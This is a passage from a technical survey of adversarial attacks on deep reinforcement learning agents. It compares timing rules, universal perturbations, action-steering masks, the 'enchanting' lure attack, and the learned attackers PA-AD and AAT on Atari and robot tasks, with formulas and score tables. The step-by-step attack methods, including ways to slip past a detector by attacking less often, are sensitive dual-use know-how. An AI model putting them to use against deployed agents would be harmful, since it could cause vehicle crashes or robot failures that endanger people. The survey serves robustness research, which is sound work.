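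The attack also uses information that a white-box attacker may not have. Sun and colleagues trained the Atari model on the console's working memory because predicted screen images don't directly give the ball's position. An attacker who uses such a model must therefore read that memory during play. The counts measure only how often the attacker strikes, and the Carlini–Wagner attack that forces each action usually has no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation.

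Sun and colleagues' test in TORCS, a car-racing simulator, gives a clearer reason to look ahead. The victim, an A3C agent, chose among a limited set of steering angles. The critical-point attack needed one perturbed step to cause a crash or loss of control, while the preference rule needed about 80 in a 400-step episode. The preference rule's attacks tended to come on straights, where the agent has strong preferences because the car earns more reward by going fast, but where a single wrong turn of the wheel does little harm. The critical-point attack tended to come when the car was near a corner and already unstable. A strong preference shows that the agent expects some actions to earn more than others, which doesn't always mean that the car is in danger.

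It is unclear how much harder brief attacks are to detect. Tekgul and Marchal built a detector that learns how often each action follows another in normal play and raises an alarm when the pattern changes. In Pong, it detected every attack they tried on DQN and A2C agents without a false alarm, but all those attacks perturbed the input consistently. They acknowledge that an attacker who knows about the detector could avoid it by striking less often, though the attack would then do less damage. Forcing two actions per point would change the pattern very little.

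### One perturbation for several frames

Kos and Song also tried computing a new perturbation at every tenth frame and adding it to that frame and the next nine. This was as effective as computing a new one for every frame. The attack that had done little harm computed perturbations equally often but left the nine frames in between clean. A perturbation evidently still works on the following frames, and clean frames give the victim time to correct its mistakes, for example by moving the paddle back.

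Reusing a perturbation saves computation but doesn't reduce the attacker's exposure, since the attacker still alters every frame. Tekgul and Marchal measured 2.1 milliseconds for one FGSM gradient against an A2C agent, so computing one every ten frames would average 0.21 milliseconds per frame.

Hussenot and colleagues went further and used a single pattern, or mask, for the whole game. Their attacker records one episode of undisturbed play, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the newest image at each step, and adds up the gradients. Under the ℓ∞ limit, the mask is ε times the sign of this sum. Under the ℓ2 limit, the attacker scales the sum to the allowed length. Gradients that keep changing sign at a pixel largely cancel, so the ℓ2 mask concentrates on pixels whose gradient keeps the same sign throughout the episode. The ℓ∞ mask changes every pixel by the full ε, even where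 the sum is close to zero.

This difference may explain what happened to Rainbow in Space Invaders. An ℓ2 mask with the same ℓ2 norm as a change of one grey level in every pixel reduced the agent to the level of random play, while the ℓ∞ mask was ineffective in tests with budgets of up to three grey levels. Across all four games (Space Invaders, Pong, Air Raid and HERO), a constant mask generally needed a budget of about 1.5 grey levels to bring DQN and Rainbow down to random play, while a new perturbation for each image needed about 0.2. The constant mask therefore had to be roughly seven times as large, though 1.5 grey levels is still very small.

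### Steering the victim with one mask per action

A mask that only spoils the victim's play can't make it take a specific action. Hussenot and colleagues therefore also prepared one mask per action, each designed to make the victim choose that action whatever is on the screen. They called this attack CopyCAT in the reworked version of their study.

During play, the attacker runs a second policy on the clean images to select an action, then adds the mask for that action to the victim's newest image. When the mask works, the victim takes the action the second policy selected. For example, if that policy selects "left", the attacker adds the "left" mask and the victim moves left.

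To compute the mask for action a, the attacker minimises the average over many recorded inputs of

−log π(a | older images + u, newest image + η) + α · ‖η‖₂²

The logarithm rewards masks that make action a more probable, and α limits the size of the mask η. The probabilities come from a softmax with T = 0.1, which is low enough to approximate the victim's rule of choosing the action with the largest Q-value. The random noise u simulates the masks already on the older images in the stack. The attacker can't know these masks in advance because they depend on the actions the second policy chose over the previous three decisions.

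The recordings include games played by both policies. Once the attack works, the victim reaches situations it would never reach through its own play, and masks trained only on its normal games might fail there.

To test how well they could control a DQN agent, Hussenot and colleagues made it copy Rainbow, which usually plays better. This is a harder test than lowering the score, because almost any disruption lowers a score, and few would raise it by accident. In Space Invaders, HERO and Air Raid, more than 95 per cent of the agent's actions matched Rainbow's preferred ones, and its return rose to Rainbow's level. An attacker could use the same method to make an agent copy a policy that plays disastrously.

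The masks are much larger than the other perturbations in this section. One that Hussenot and colleagues show for Space Invaders changes some pixels by 75 grey levels, or about 0.29 on the scale from 0 to 1. Its Euclidean length is 353 grey levels, the same as changing only 22 pixels by 75 levels each, so most of the screen stays almost the same. They argue that the masks would not alter how a person plays, but they support this with pictures rather than a test with human players.

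Computing a new perturbation for each image let them steer the victim with much smaller changes. With a budget of about 1.5 grey levels, DQN nearly reached Rainbow's average score in Space Invaders. One-step FGSM could move the victim off its preferred action but could not reliably make it take a chosen one, so the best results came from multi-step attacks.

The attacker could also control an untrained DQN network with random weights. The network reached Rainbow's score with budgets of 5 grey levels in Space Invaders and 10 in HERO, and all the skill came from the attacker's choice of actions. Controlling this network took larger changes than controlling a trained one.

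### Universal perturbations

Tekgul and Marchal adapted a method from image classification to find a universal perturbation, meaning a fixed change that works on almost any input. Their main version, UAP-S, prepares it as follows:

1. Record one episode of the victim's play and copy its network.
2. Keep only the inputs at which the choice of action matters. The test resembles Lin and colleagues' rule, but it uses the variance of the softmax probabilities and keeps inputs at or above the episode's average.
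3. Start with r = 0. For each remaining input, check whether adding r changes the victim's action. If it doesn't, find the smallest extra change that does, add it to r, and cut back any value that exceeds ε.
4. Go through the inputs again until r changes the action on 95 per cent of them, or until a maximum number of passes.

The timing rule therefore selects the inputs used for preparation. During play, the attacker adds r at every step.

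For step 3, Tekgul and Marchal use DeepFool, an attack that treats the network as linear near the current input. The distance to the point where a rival action b overtakes the preferred action a* is then

| Q(b) − Q(a*) | / ‖ ∇Q(b) − ∇Q(a*) ‖₂

DeepFool moves the input towards the nearest alternative action, recomputes the gradients and repeats until the agent's action changes. In the earlier linear example, with a gap of 0.2 and every weight of size 0.01, the gradient has a length of 1.68, so the distance to the decision boundary is 0.119. Spread evenly, that distance requires a change of about 0.0007 per input value, the same as FGSM needed.

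For A2C victims, Tekgul and Marchal copy the critic and say that the attacker can obtain Q-values by calculating V(s) for each action. But V(s) doesn't depend on the action, so anyone repeating the attack would need to use the actor's outputs or predict the next state.

UAP-S computes a different pattern for each of the four images in the stack. Tekgul and Marchal describe a victim that builds its input at every fourth observation. If all four images are new each time, the attacker can add the four patterns in turn as the images arrive. In the standard overlapping stack, an image keeps its original pattern as it moves back, so the attacker would have to rewrite stored images to put the intended pattern in each position. A second version, UAP-O, avoids this problem by averaging the gradients over the four images and using one pattern for all of them.

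The third version, OSFW(U), is simpler. It builds on OSFW, an attack that Xiao and colleagues proposed in 2019. OSFW averages the loss gradients over the first inputs of an episode, takes the sign of each component of the average, and adds the result to the remaining inputs. OSFW(U) averages the gradients over a recorded episode instead, so the perturbation is ready before play starts.

Tekgul and Marchal tested these attacks on DQN, A2C and PPO agents in Pong, Breakout and Freeway. Each average covers ten games. The returns below are for DQN agents at ε = 0.01, and the times are for DQN in Pong.

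| Attack | Return in Pong | Return in Freeway | Preparation | Time during play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 21 | 34 | – | – |
| FGSM | −21 | 0 | none | 1.3 ms per input |
| OSFW | −20 | 2.0 | none | 5.3 s per episode |
| UAP-S | −21 | 2.1 | 36 s | 0.027 ms per input |
| UAP-O | −19.8 | 4.0 | 138 s | 0.027 ms per input |
| OSFW(U) | −21 | 0.5 | 5.3 s | 0.027 ms per input |

At this budget, nearly all the attacks brought the return close to its minimum in Breakout and the two games shown. The PPO agent in Freeway was the exception. The attacks differed more at smaller budgets. FGSM was the strongest overall, and UAP-S came second in almost every test. UAP-S cut the return by more than half in every test once ε reached 0.004, while UAP-O needed an ε of about 0.006.

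These results seem to conflict with Hussenot and colleagues' finding that a constant ℓ∞ mask was ineffective against Rainbow in Space Invaders. The two studies attacked different agents in different games, and they also computed their perturbations differently. Hussenot and colleagues computed their mask as if the older images in the stack were clean, although during play those images carried the mask too. Tekgul and Marchal computed the effect of altering all four images together. No experiment has isolated the effect of each difference.

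Tekgul and Marchal suggest that the fixed pattern in OSFW(U) works partly because consecutive Atari screens are similar. They tested this on a classifier of ordinary photographs, where each image is unrelated to the last. OSFW(U) changed the label of at most 30 per cent of the images, compared with a published figure of 78 per cent for the method behind UAP-S.

More recent work extends the idea to robots that learn by imitating recorded demonstrations instead of from rewards. *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (2025) tested universal perturbations on several such policies in three simulated tasks, Lift, Can and Square. A diffusion policy, which generates its actions by gradually removing noise, succeeded in 99 per cent of attempts at Can under a random perturbation and in none under a universal one. Its success rate fell from 96 to 12 per cent in Square, but only from 100 to 97 per cent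 in Lift, which tolerates larger errors in the robot's movements. A perturbation prepared on the diffusion policy also cut a simpler policy's success rate in Can from 72 to 1 per cent.

### What the attacker needs before play

Tekgul and Marchal compare the 0.027 milliseconds their universal attacks took with 1.8 milliseconds for earlier attacks. The 1.8 matches FGSM's average time against the DQN, A2C and PPO agents in Pong, so the universal attacks were about 67 times faster than FGSM. But FGSM already fitted comfortably between frames on their hardware. Speed would matter more on a slower machine or against a victim with a much larger network. Of the attacks they measured, only OSFW is too slow, because it would have to pause the game for several seconds or let about a hundred decisions pass before using its perturbation.

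The stronger advantage of a prepared perturbation is that the attacker needs less access during play. Whole-stack FGSM has to rewrite stored images, and even a per-image version needs a gradient for each new image. An attacker with a universal perturbation needs the weights only in advance, and during play needs only a way to add a fixed pattern to incoming images. The work is done in preparation instead, and the amount varies widely.

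| Attack | Before play | At each step |
|---|---|---|
| Preference rule, Lin and colleagues | A threshold suited to the victim | Run the victim's network; if triggered, search for a perturbation |
| Value rule, Kos and Song | A threshold suited to the critic | Run the critic; if triggered, compute one gradient |
| Critical point, Sun and colleagues | About 20 million frames to train a model of the game, a danger formula and a threshold | Predict the result of every short action sequence; if triggered, search for perturbations |
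| Constant mask, Hussenot and colleagues | One recorded episode | Add the mask |
| CopyCAT, Hussenot and colleagues | 25 episodes from each policy and 1,000 optimisation steps per mask | Run the policy to be copied and add the mask for its action |
| UAP-S, UAP-O and OSFW(U), Tekgul and Marchal | One recorded episode and, in Pong, between 5 seconds and 2.3 minutes of computing | Add the perturbation |

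Choosing the thresholds takes some care. An attacker with one recorded episode can run the victim's network on it and set β so that a quarter of the recorded steps exceed it. This controls how often the attack would trigger in normal play, but the victim will meet different situations once it starts making mistakes, and the attacker can't tell from the recording how much damage the attack will do. Sun and colleagues' threshold, Δ, also needs careful choice. Their attack worked well with Δ between 9 and 56 in Pong, but only between 23 and 43 in Breakout. Below those ranges the attacker strikes when an attack does little harm, and above them it rarely strikes.

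## Attacks that plan across an episode

The critical-point attack looks only two forced actions ahead, and most of the other attacks described so far evaluate each step separately. This can lead an attacker to cause a mistake that lowers the agent's score less than another would. In the earlier example, the agent can stop with 6 points or go on to a second choice between 10 points and 0. Suppose it is an A2C agent that goes on with probability 0.8 and then takes the 10 points with probability 0.9, and that the attacker's budget lets it shift the first probability by up to 0.2 and the second by up to 0.5.

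| Attack | Probability of going on | Probability of taking 10 | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.9 | 8.4 |
| Each step judged alone | 0.6 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| Planned | 1.0 | 0.4 | 4.0 |

Without an attack, continuing is worth 9 points to the victim and stopping is worth 6, so an attacker who judges each step alone pushes the victim towards stopping. But the attacker will also attack the second choice, which reduces the value of continuing to 4 points. Making the victim stop therefore leaves it with 2 more points than if it had continued.

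If a weaker attacker could shift the second probability by only 0.2, going on would be worth 7 points, and stopping would be the worse outcome for the victim. So the best perturbation at the current step depends on how much damage the attacker can do later, which the victim's Q-values don't account for. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* uses the same point to prove that MinQ can fail, because the action MinQ steers the victim away from may lead to a state where the victim is easier to attack.

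### Luring the victim to a chosen state

Lin and colleagues proposed a planning attack in 2017, in the same study as their preference rule. Their "enchanting attack" tries to bring the victim to a target state that the attacker has picked in advance, such as a self-driving car hitting a particular obstacle. It needs a network that predicts what the screen will look like after a given sequence of actions. Training this network takes no information about the victim. To reach a target H steps away, the attacker does the following at each step:

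1. Sample 2,000 sequences of H actions.
2. Predict the final screen for each sequence and measure its Euclidean distance from the target screen.
3. Keep the 400 sequences that end closest to the target, and adjust the sampling probabilities to match them.
4. Repeat the sampling for a few rounds, then choose the sequence that ends closest.
5. Use the Carlini–Wagner attack to make the victim take the first action of that sequence.
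6. Wait for the real next screen and plan again from there.

The search in the first four steps is called the cross-entropy method. If 300 of the 400 sequences kept in one round start with "up", for example, the next round samples "up" as the first action with probability 0.75. Six actions over 40 steps give about 10³¹ possible sequences, which is too many to try. The settings listed by Lin and colleagues suggest five rounds, or 10,000 predicted outcomes per step of play. That would be hard to compute between frames, but an emulator can be paused while the search runs.

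Replanning at every step lets the attack recover when the victim doesn't take the intended action, because the next plan starts from the game's actual state.

To avoid choosing targets by hand, Lin and colleagues generated them at random. They let the agent play up to some point, saved the state of the emulator, played H random actions and recorded the resulting screen. They then restored the saved state and ran the attack. They counted the attack as a success if the final screen was within a fixed distance of the recorded one. They started from ten points spread over an episode and tried values of H from 1 to 120.

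The abstract reports a success rate of more than 70 per cent, but the attack reached this rate in only three of the five games, with targets up to about 40 steps away, or under three seconds of play. It fell short in Seaquest and Chopper Command. Both games have several enemies that move at random, so the network predicted their screens less accurately and the attacker planned from those inaccurate predictions. The distance measure probably made the results worse. It compares whole screens, so an enemy in the wrong place counts against the attack even if the victim's submarine is exactly where the attacker wanted it.

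The 70 per cent success rate is also hard to interpret. Lin and colleagues don't report how often an unattacked agent would have ended up close enough to the target, which matters most for targets only a few steps away. If each starting point gave one trial, 70 per cent means seven successes in ten trials. Because the targets were random, the test measures how well the attacker can steer the victim but gives little evidence of how much harm the steering could do.

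### The attacker's own decision problem

An attacker who wants to lower the score can plan without a target screen by treating the victim, whose weights are fixed, as part of the game. The attacker sees a state, chooses an altered input, and receives the negative of the victim's reward. The victim's and the game's responses determine the next state. This is a Markov decision process, so the attacker can in principle solve it with the same methods that trained the victim.

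Zhang and colleagues pointed this out in 2020. The lowest value to which an attacker can reduce a fixed victim satisfies

Ṽ\*(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) · Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) · [ R(s, a, s′) + γ · Ṽ\*(s′) ]

This equation adds a minimum to the earlier one for a victim under attack. At every state, the attacker picks the input within the budget that gives the lowest total of immediate reward and later value. The later value is Ṽ\*(s′), the value under continued attack, whereas MinQ uses the victim's own Q-values.

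For the agent in the example, with γ = 1, the value at the second choice is 0.4 × 10 = 4. At the first choice, the attacker can set the probability p of continuing anywhere between 0.6 and 1, and the expected return is 4p + 6(1 − p). This reaches its minimum of 4 when p = 1. Setting p = 1 is the planned attack in the table.

*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* proves that a single attacker can minimize the victim's expected return from every state at once. This attacker is deterministic and uses only the current state. Remembering earlier steps wouldn't help it if the state contains everything that affects the game's future and the victim's next action. Memory does matter for an attacker that can attack only a limited number of times, or that can't change the images already in the victim's stack.

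### Why learning whole images fails

Zhang and colleagues trained attackers on this problem directly in 2021. Their method, SA-RL, trains a network by trial and error to take in the state and output the perturbation, without needing the victim's weights. It works well on simulated robots, whose inputs are short lists of numbers. In tests from *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, SA-RL cut a PPO agent's average reward from 3,167 to 636 on Hopper, which has 11 inputs, and from 5,687 to −872 on Ant, a four-legged robot with 111 inputs.

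On Atari games, the same method had almost no effect. The DQN agent in Pong still won by 20 points, and the A2C agent in Breakout scored 353 instead of 356. In all 13 tests, the victim's score under SA-RL was close to its score under random signs.

The attacker's action here is an entire image, so it has to choose thousands of numbers at each step, and its only feedback is a single number, the reward. The start of training is probably also difficult, because the attacker begins by trying random perturbations, and random perturbations of this size hardly affect the victim. Nearly everything it tries gets the same result, so it has little to learn from. SA-RL had only as many training steps as the method it was tested against, so a much longer run might have done better.

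In 2021, Russo and Proutiere tried to make the problem smaller by extracting a few features from the screen before training the attacker. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* objects that this requires knowing which features matter in each game.

### Splitting the attack in two

PA-AD, the method proposed in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, shrinks the problem without any knowledge of the game. The game responds only to the victim's actions, so a perturbation matters only through its effect on the victim's action probabilities, and an Atari agent has at most 18 of those. The attacker has to learn by trial and error how changing these probabilities affects the score, because that depends only on the game. Finding a perturbation that produces a given change depends only on the victim's network, so an attacker with the weights can use a gradient to find it.

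PA-AD gives these two jobs to separate programs. The "director" is a learned policy that looks at the state and decides what the victim should do. The "actor" searches for the pixels that bring this about. (It has nothing to do with the actor in A3C.) One step of training goes like this:

1. The director sees the true state and proposes a change to the victim's behaviour.
2. The actor computes a perturbation within the budget that comes as close as possible to that change.
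3. The victim acts on the altered input and receives its reward.
4. The director records the state, its proposal, the negative of the reward and the next state, and learns from them with any standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

Against a DQN victim, the director's proposal is simply a target action t. The actor then looks for the input that maximises

p(t | ŝ) − max p(b | ŝ)

where the maximum is over all actions b other than t. If the result is positive, the victim takes the target action. In Pong the director chooses among six actions, while an end-to-end attacker has to choose a whole image.

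An A2C victim samples its actions, so the director outputs a direction in which to move the action probabilities. The direction has one number per action, and the numbers sum to zero because the probabilities must still sum to 1. With the actions "up", "stay" and "down", the direction (−1, 0, 1) moves probability from "up" to "down".

The director only has to choose the direction in which to move the victim's action probabilities, not the distance. If the attacker changes the victim's behaviour in only one state, the value of the policy rises steadily, falls steadily or stays the same along any straight line from the original probabilities. In the example, the expected return 4p + 6(1 − p) keeps falling as p rises to 1. A harmful direction does the most harm at its far end, so the actor always moves the probabilities as far as the budget allows.

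### What the optimality theorem assumes

*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* proves that the best possible director, working with this actor, gives the most harmful attack within the budget. The proof covers any fixed victim and any budget, but it assumes that the game has a finite number of states and that the actor solves its search problem exactly. In practice, the director is a neural network trained for a limited time and is not guaranteed to find the best policy. The actor described for the experiments takes a single FGSM step, which may miss an input within the budget that would have worked.

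The A2C version makes one more approximation. Exactly following the director's direction is a difficult constraint, so the actor instead maximises

‖π(ŝ) − π(s)‖ + λ · cos( π(ŝ) − π(s), d )

Here d is the proposed direction, and the cosine is 1 when the change in probabilities points exactly along d and 0 when it is at right angles to it. The weight λ was 1 in the reported tests. This formula can prefer a large change in the wrong direction to a small one in the right direction. Suppose the victim's probabilities for "up", "stay" and "down" are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the director asks for (−1, 0, 1):

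| New probabilities (up, stay, down) | Size of change | Cosine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.14 | 1.0 | 1.14 |
| 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.5 | 0.92 |
| 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 1.21 |

The actor would choose the last row, in which "down" is no more likely than before. The exact version of the problem would allow only the first row.

*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* argues that this approximation weakens the attack less than the difficulty of training a good attacker on a large problem does, and cites the failure of SA-RL as evidence. This is plausible, partly because the director learns from the rewards that actually follow its choices. If the actor keeps failing to make the victim choose "down" in some state, the director can learn to target a different action there. A weak actor therefore limits the attack without misleading the director about the consequences of its choices.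 But the attack is then the best only among those the actor can carry out, so the victim's true worst-case score may be lower than the scores PA-AD produces.

### Scores of the learned attackers

The victims, budgets and 1,000-episode averages are the same as in the earlier comparison of objectives. SA-RL and PA-AD both trained with ACKTR, an actor-critic algorithm, for the same number of steps.

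| Victim and game | No attack | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN Boxing | 96 | 94 | 19 |
| DQN Pong | 21 | 20 | −21 |
| DQN RoadRunner | 46,278 | 43,615 | 0 |
| DQN Freeway | 34 | 34 | 9 |
| DQN Seaquest | 10,650 | 8,152 | 2,304 |
| DQN Alien | 1,623 | 1,693 | 256 |
| DQN Tutankham | 227 | 202 | 0 |
| A2C Breakout | 356 | 353 | 44 |
| A2C Seaquest | 1,752 | 1,752 | 4 |
| A2C Pong | 20 | 20 | −13 |
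| A2C Alien | 1,615 | 1,661 | 507 |
| A2C Tutankham | 258 | 260 | 71 |
| A2C RoadRunner | 34,367 | 36,550 | 2,773 |

PA-AD produced the lowest average score against each of the 13 victims. The DQN agent in Pong lost every point, and the DQN agent in RoadRunner scored nothing, whereas the best attack that treats each step separately left it with 5,765 points. PA-AD's actor takes one gradient step where the momentum attack takes ten, so extra computation on each image can't explain the lead.

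PA-AD's lead is sometimes small. In Pong, it cut A2C's average score to −13, and the momentum attack cut it to −11. In Seaquest, the two attacks cut DQN's average score to 2,304 and 2,337, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Averaging over 1,000 episodes evens out random variation between episodes but not between training runs, so a director retrained from different starting weights might do somewhat better or worse.

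PA-AD requires more of the attacker than MinBest, which needs only the victim's weights. PA-AD's director has to attack the same victim in the same game over many episodes before it becomes effective. This is no obstacle for developers testing their own agents, but it could be a serious one for an intruder.

The robot tests fit the explanation that SA-RL fails because images are so large. PA-AD did more damage than SA-RL on three of the four robots. The gap was widest on Ant, which has by far the most inputs. PA-AD reduced Ant's reward to −2,580, while SA-RL reduced it to −872. On HalfCheetah, which has 17 inputs, SA-RL did more damage, reducing the reward to −660 compared with −356 for PA-AD.

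### Learning from recorded attacks

The advantage-based temporal attack (AAT), which He and colleagues proposed in 2026, trains a transformer on recordings of other attacks. For the white-box version, they recorded 40,000 episodes of attacks on the victim, 8,000 with each of five methods: FGSM, random noise, Kos and Song's value rule, Lin and colleagues' preference rule, and EDGE, which also attacks selected steps. The transformer takes recent screens, actions and perturbations as input, over windows of 5, 10 and 20 steps, and outputs the next perturbation.

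Copying these recordings would at best reproduce the attacks in them. AAT therefore also estimates the advantage A of each recorded perturbation, meaning how much better it worked than the attacker could expect in that situation. It then shrinks extreme estimates, which are likely to be errors:

Ã = A / ( 1 + λ|A| )

With λ = 1, an estimate of 0.1 becomes 0.09 and an estimate of 10 becomes 0.91. During an attack, a separate network predicts the highest advantage for the current state, and the transformer generates a perturbation to match it. This lets AAT combine the good moments of many mediocre recordings.

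He et al. tested AAT on DQN, A3C, TRPO and PPO agents in six Atari games, averaging results over ten runs. They compared it with eight other attacks, including PA-AD; TSGE, which uses a separately trained deceptive policy; and AdvRL-GAN, which generates the altered images with a neural network. The table gives the white-box returns for DQN and A3C.

| Victim and game | No attack | FGSM | PA-AD | AAT | Best of the other eight |
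|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN Breakout | 356 | 34.3 | 46.4 | 6.6 | 6.4 (TSGE) |
| DQN Pong | 19.8 | −20.31 | −21.00 | −20.96 | −21.00 (PA-AD) |
| DQN Chopper Command | 3,556 | 401 | 789 | 409 | 401 (FGSM) |
| DQN Seaquest | 2,385 | 17.4 | 19.0 | 18.3 | 17.4 (FGSM) |
| DQN Qbert | 17,891 | 165 | 152 | 51 | 48 (TSGE) |
| DQN Space Invaders | 1,005 | 124 | 151 | 60 | 103 (TSGE) |
| A3C Breakout | 385 | 35.5 | 53.9 | 8.2 | 9.1 (AdvRL-GAN) |
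| A3C Pong | 21.0 | −20.35 | −19.80 | −20.61 | −20.35 (FGSM) |
| A3C Chopper Command | 3,864 | 468 | 1,335 | 410 | 468 (FGSM) |
| A3C Seaquest | 2,857 | 65.4 | 17.6 | 20.2 | 17.6 (PA-AD) |
| A3C Qbert | 21,840 | 189 | 149 | 60 | 84 (TSGE) |
| A3C Space Invaders | 1,185 | 136 | 164 | 51 | 86 (TSGE) |

AAT was the strongest attack in five of the six games against A3C, but in only one against DQN. He et al. report that it beat earlier attacks that learn from rewards by about 3 per cent overall. The largest leads in the table are in Space Invaders, at 4 per cent of the DQN agent's unattacked score and 3 per cent of the A3C agent's.

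FGSM beat PA-AD in four of the six games against each victim, whereas PA-AD had won all 13 Atari comparisons in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*. The budget may partly explain this. He and colleagues allowed perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to 1.5. If this covers the whole stack on the scale from 0 to 1, it equals a change of about 2.3 grey levels in every input value, many times the budgets in the earlier tests. With a budget that large, even a one-step attack brings most scores near the minimum, so planning can't lower them much further. PA-AD also depends on how well its director was trained, which could differ between the two studies.

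These figures need some caution. He and colleagues also ran black-box tests, in which the attacker lacked the weights. All the Qbert averages from those tests, and nearly all the Space Invaders averages, match the white-box ones to two decimal places. Separate experiments would hardly ever agree so exactly, so some columns may be copies.

AAT's results also vary a great deal with the recordings it is trained on. In a further test, He and colleagues trained it on 20,000 episodes in which FGSM had cut the victim's reward by more than 80 per cent. The DQN agent in Seaquest then scored 360 points, compared with 18 in the main table. When AAT was trained on recordings of random attacks, the agent scored 2,326, close to its 2,385 without an attack. AAT evidently can't discover a strong attack if the recordings contain none.

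He and colleagues attribute AAT's results to its use of past steps, and criticise PA-AD for choosing each perturbation from the current state alone. Theory gives this criticism only limited support. If the attacker rewrites the victim's whole input at every step, earlier perturbations affect the present only through the state of the game, so the best attacker can ignore them. The history could still help a real attacker, because the screen doesn't show the game's full state and because past steps may make a good perturbation easier to guess. In He and colleagues' tests, extending the history from one five-step window to three made the attack stronger, and adding more windows brought little further gain.

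## Why small perturbations work, and whether DQN or A3C is weaker

All these attacks depend on the network choosing a different action when its input barely changes. Goodfellow and colleagues explained how thousands of tiny changes to an input can add up to a large change in the output. Their explanation doesn't show why an agent that plays Pong perfectly has so little margin for error, or whether DQN training leaves less margin than A3C training.

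### Different actions around one image

Kos and Song mapped the actions that their A3C agent chose around a single Pong frame, x. They moved away from it in two directions at once:

x + u·d₁ + v·d₂

Here d₁ is the FGSM perturbation scaled to length 1, and d₂ is a random direction perpendicular to it. Each pair (u, v) is a point on a two-dimensional map, with the original frame at (0, 0). The frame has 1,764 pixels, so an FGSM perturbation with ε = 0.001 has length 0.042 and moves the frame to (0.042, 0). At each point, Kos and Song sampled seven actions from the policy and coloured the point by the most common one.

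The map consisted of many fragments instead of a few large regions. It stayed fragmented when buttons with the same effect were merged, leaving only "up", "down" and "stay". If the policy really looks like this, a small perturbation is always enough to reach a different action.

But the sampling may make the map look more fragmented than the policy is. If the policy gives two actions probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, the less likely action is drawn more often in 39 per cent of sets of seven draws, so neighbouring points would often get different colours even if their probabilities were the same. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the less likely action is drawn more often in only about 0.3 per cent of sets. The fragments could therefore come from sharp boundaries in the policy or just from nearly equal probabilities. A map of the most probable action at each point would distinguish the two.

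Fragmentation is also a poor guide to vulnerability. Kos and Song retrained the agent on perturbed frames, which made it more resistant to FGSM, but its maps looked even more fragmented than before. The maps also show the surroundings of only one frame.

### Directions that work across states and games

The success of universal perturbations suggests that the weak directions around different images are related, so an attacker need not search again at every step. Korkmaz tested how well a single direction transfers between inputs, using double DQN agents. Korkmaz computed a perturbation at one random state, then added it to every input in a different episode, either of the same game or of another one. Korkmaz fixed the Euclidean length of the perturbation at a level where random noise did little harm.

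The table gives the impact on the score, averaged over ten episodes. An impact of 0 means no loss, and 1 means the agent scored as badly as if it had chosen the worst action at every step. Most columns use an elastic-net attack, which penalises both the total change and the Euclidean length of the perturbation. It therefore alters fewer pixels than the Carlini–Wagner attack, which penalises only the length.

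| Victim's game | New perturbation at each state | One direction, same game | One direction, other game | Other game, Carlini–Wagner | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| RoadRunner | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| JamesBond | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| CrazyClimber | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| TimePilot | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
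| Pong | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.05 |

In four of the six games, perturbing every state in one fixed direction did more damage than using a new perturbation at each state. In JamesBond, the fixed direction kept pushing the agent towards the same action, whereas the new perturbations pushed it towards a different action each time. The repeated push stopped the agent from jumping far enough to clear obstacles. In CrazyClimber, 71 per cent of the changed actions became the same action, and the agent got stuck.

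A linear model shows how this can happen. Suppose the agent scores each action by multiplying the input values by that action's weights and adding up the results. Adding a small multiple of action b's weights to the input then raises b's score by the same amount on every screen. Korkmaz proves that, under some conditions on the weights and scores, the direction of b's weights is a high-sensitivity direction if b is a mistake that loses a lot of reward in enough of the states where the agent earns its reward.

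The results across games are less consistent. Elastic-net directions from another game did far more harm than noise in all six games, but Carlini–Wagner directions did no more harm than noise in three of them. So whether two games appear to share a weakness depends partly on the attack used.

Korkmaz attributes the shared directions to "non-robust features", patterns on the screen that help an agent choose well but that a small perturbation can alter. Korkmaz argues that these features come from the games, not from any one training method. To support this, Korkmaz took directions from ordinary agents and applied them to agents that played the same games but were trained to resist attacks. The impact was 0.40 in RoadRunner, 0.76 in BankHeist and 1.00 in Pong.

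This is good evidence that the weakness is not limited to one network. It is weaker evidence that the games cause it, because the test included only agents from the DQN family and none from A3C. Random noise is also a limited control. Much of it cancels out, whereas a patterned perturbation might do harm even if it matched nothing the agent had learned. Adding patterns computed from untrained networks would test this.

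### Small average errors and large rare ones

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, attribute DQN's vulnerability to small perturbations to how its training measures error. They assume that a perturbation within the budget never changes the best action, meaning the one with the highest value under Q\*. Q\* is the exact solution to the Bellman equation, which nobody knows for an Atari game. Under this assumption, an agent that used Q\* would choose the same action on the clean and perturbed inputs, so the attack would have no effect. The best policy without an attacker would also be the best policy under attack, and real agents would fail only because their networks approximate Q\* imperfectly.

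Taken literally, the assumption is too strong for a continuous set of states. If a chain of small steps connects two states and the best action can't change at any step, it must be the same at both ends. Li and colleagues reply that exceptions are rare, because they lie within ε of a tie between actions or of a jump in Q\*. They estimate the size of this exceptional set as roughly εᵈ, where d is the number of input values. That is tiny, but the estimate is right only if the exceptions surround isolated points. If the best action changes along a whole surface in input space, the strip of exceptions around it shrinks only in proportion to ε.

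Atari games largely avoid this difficulty because their screens don't change continuously. In Pong, the ball moves by whole pixels, and each move changes some pixels by many grey levels. An image that differs from a real screen by less than one grey level therefore doesn't show another position in the game. Assuming that it has the same best action as the real screen seems reasonable for such small ℓ∞ budgets, but is more doubtful under the ℓ1 limit, where an attacker can draw a second ball.

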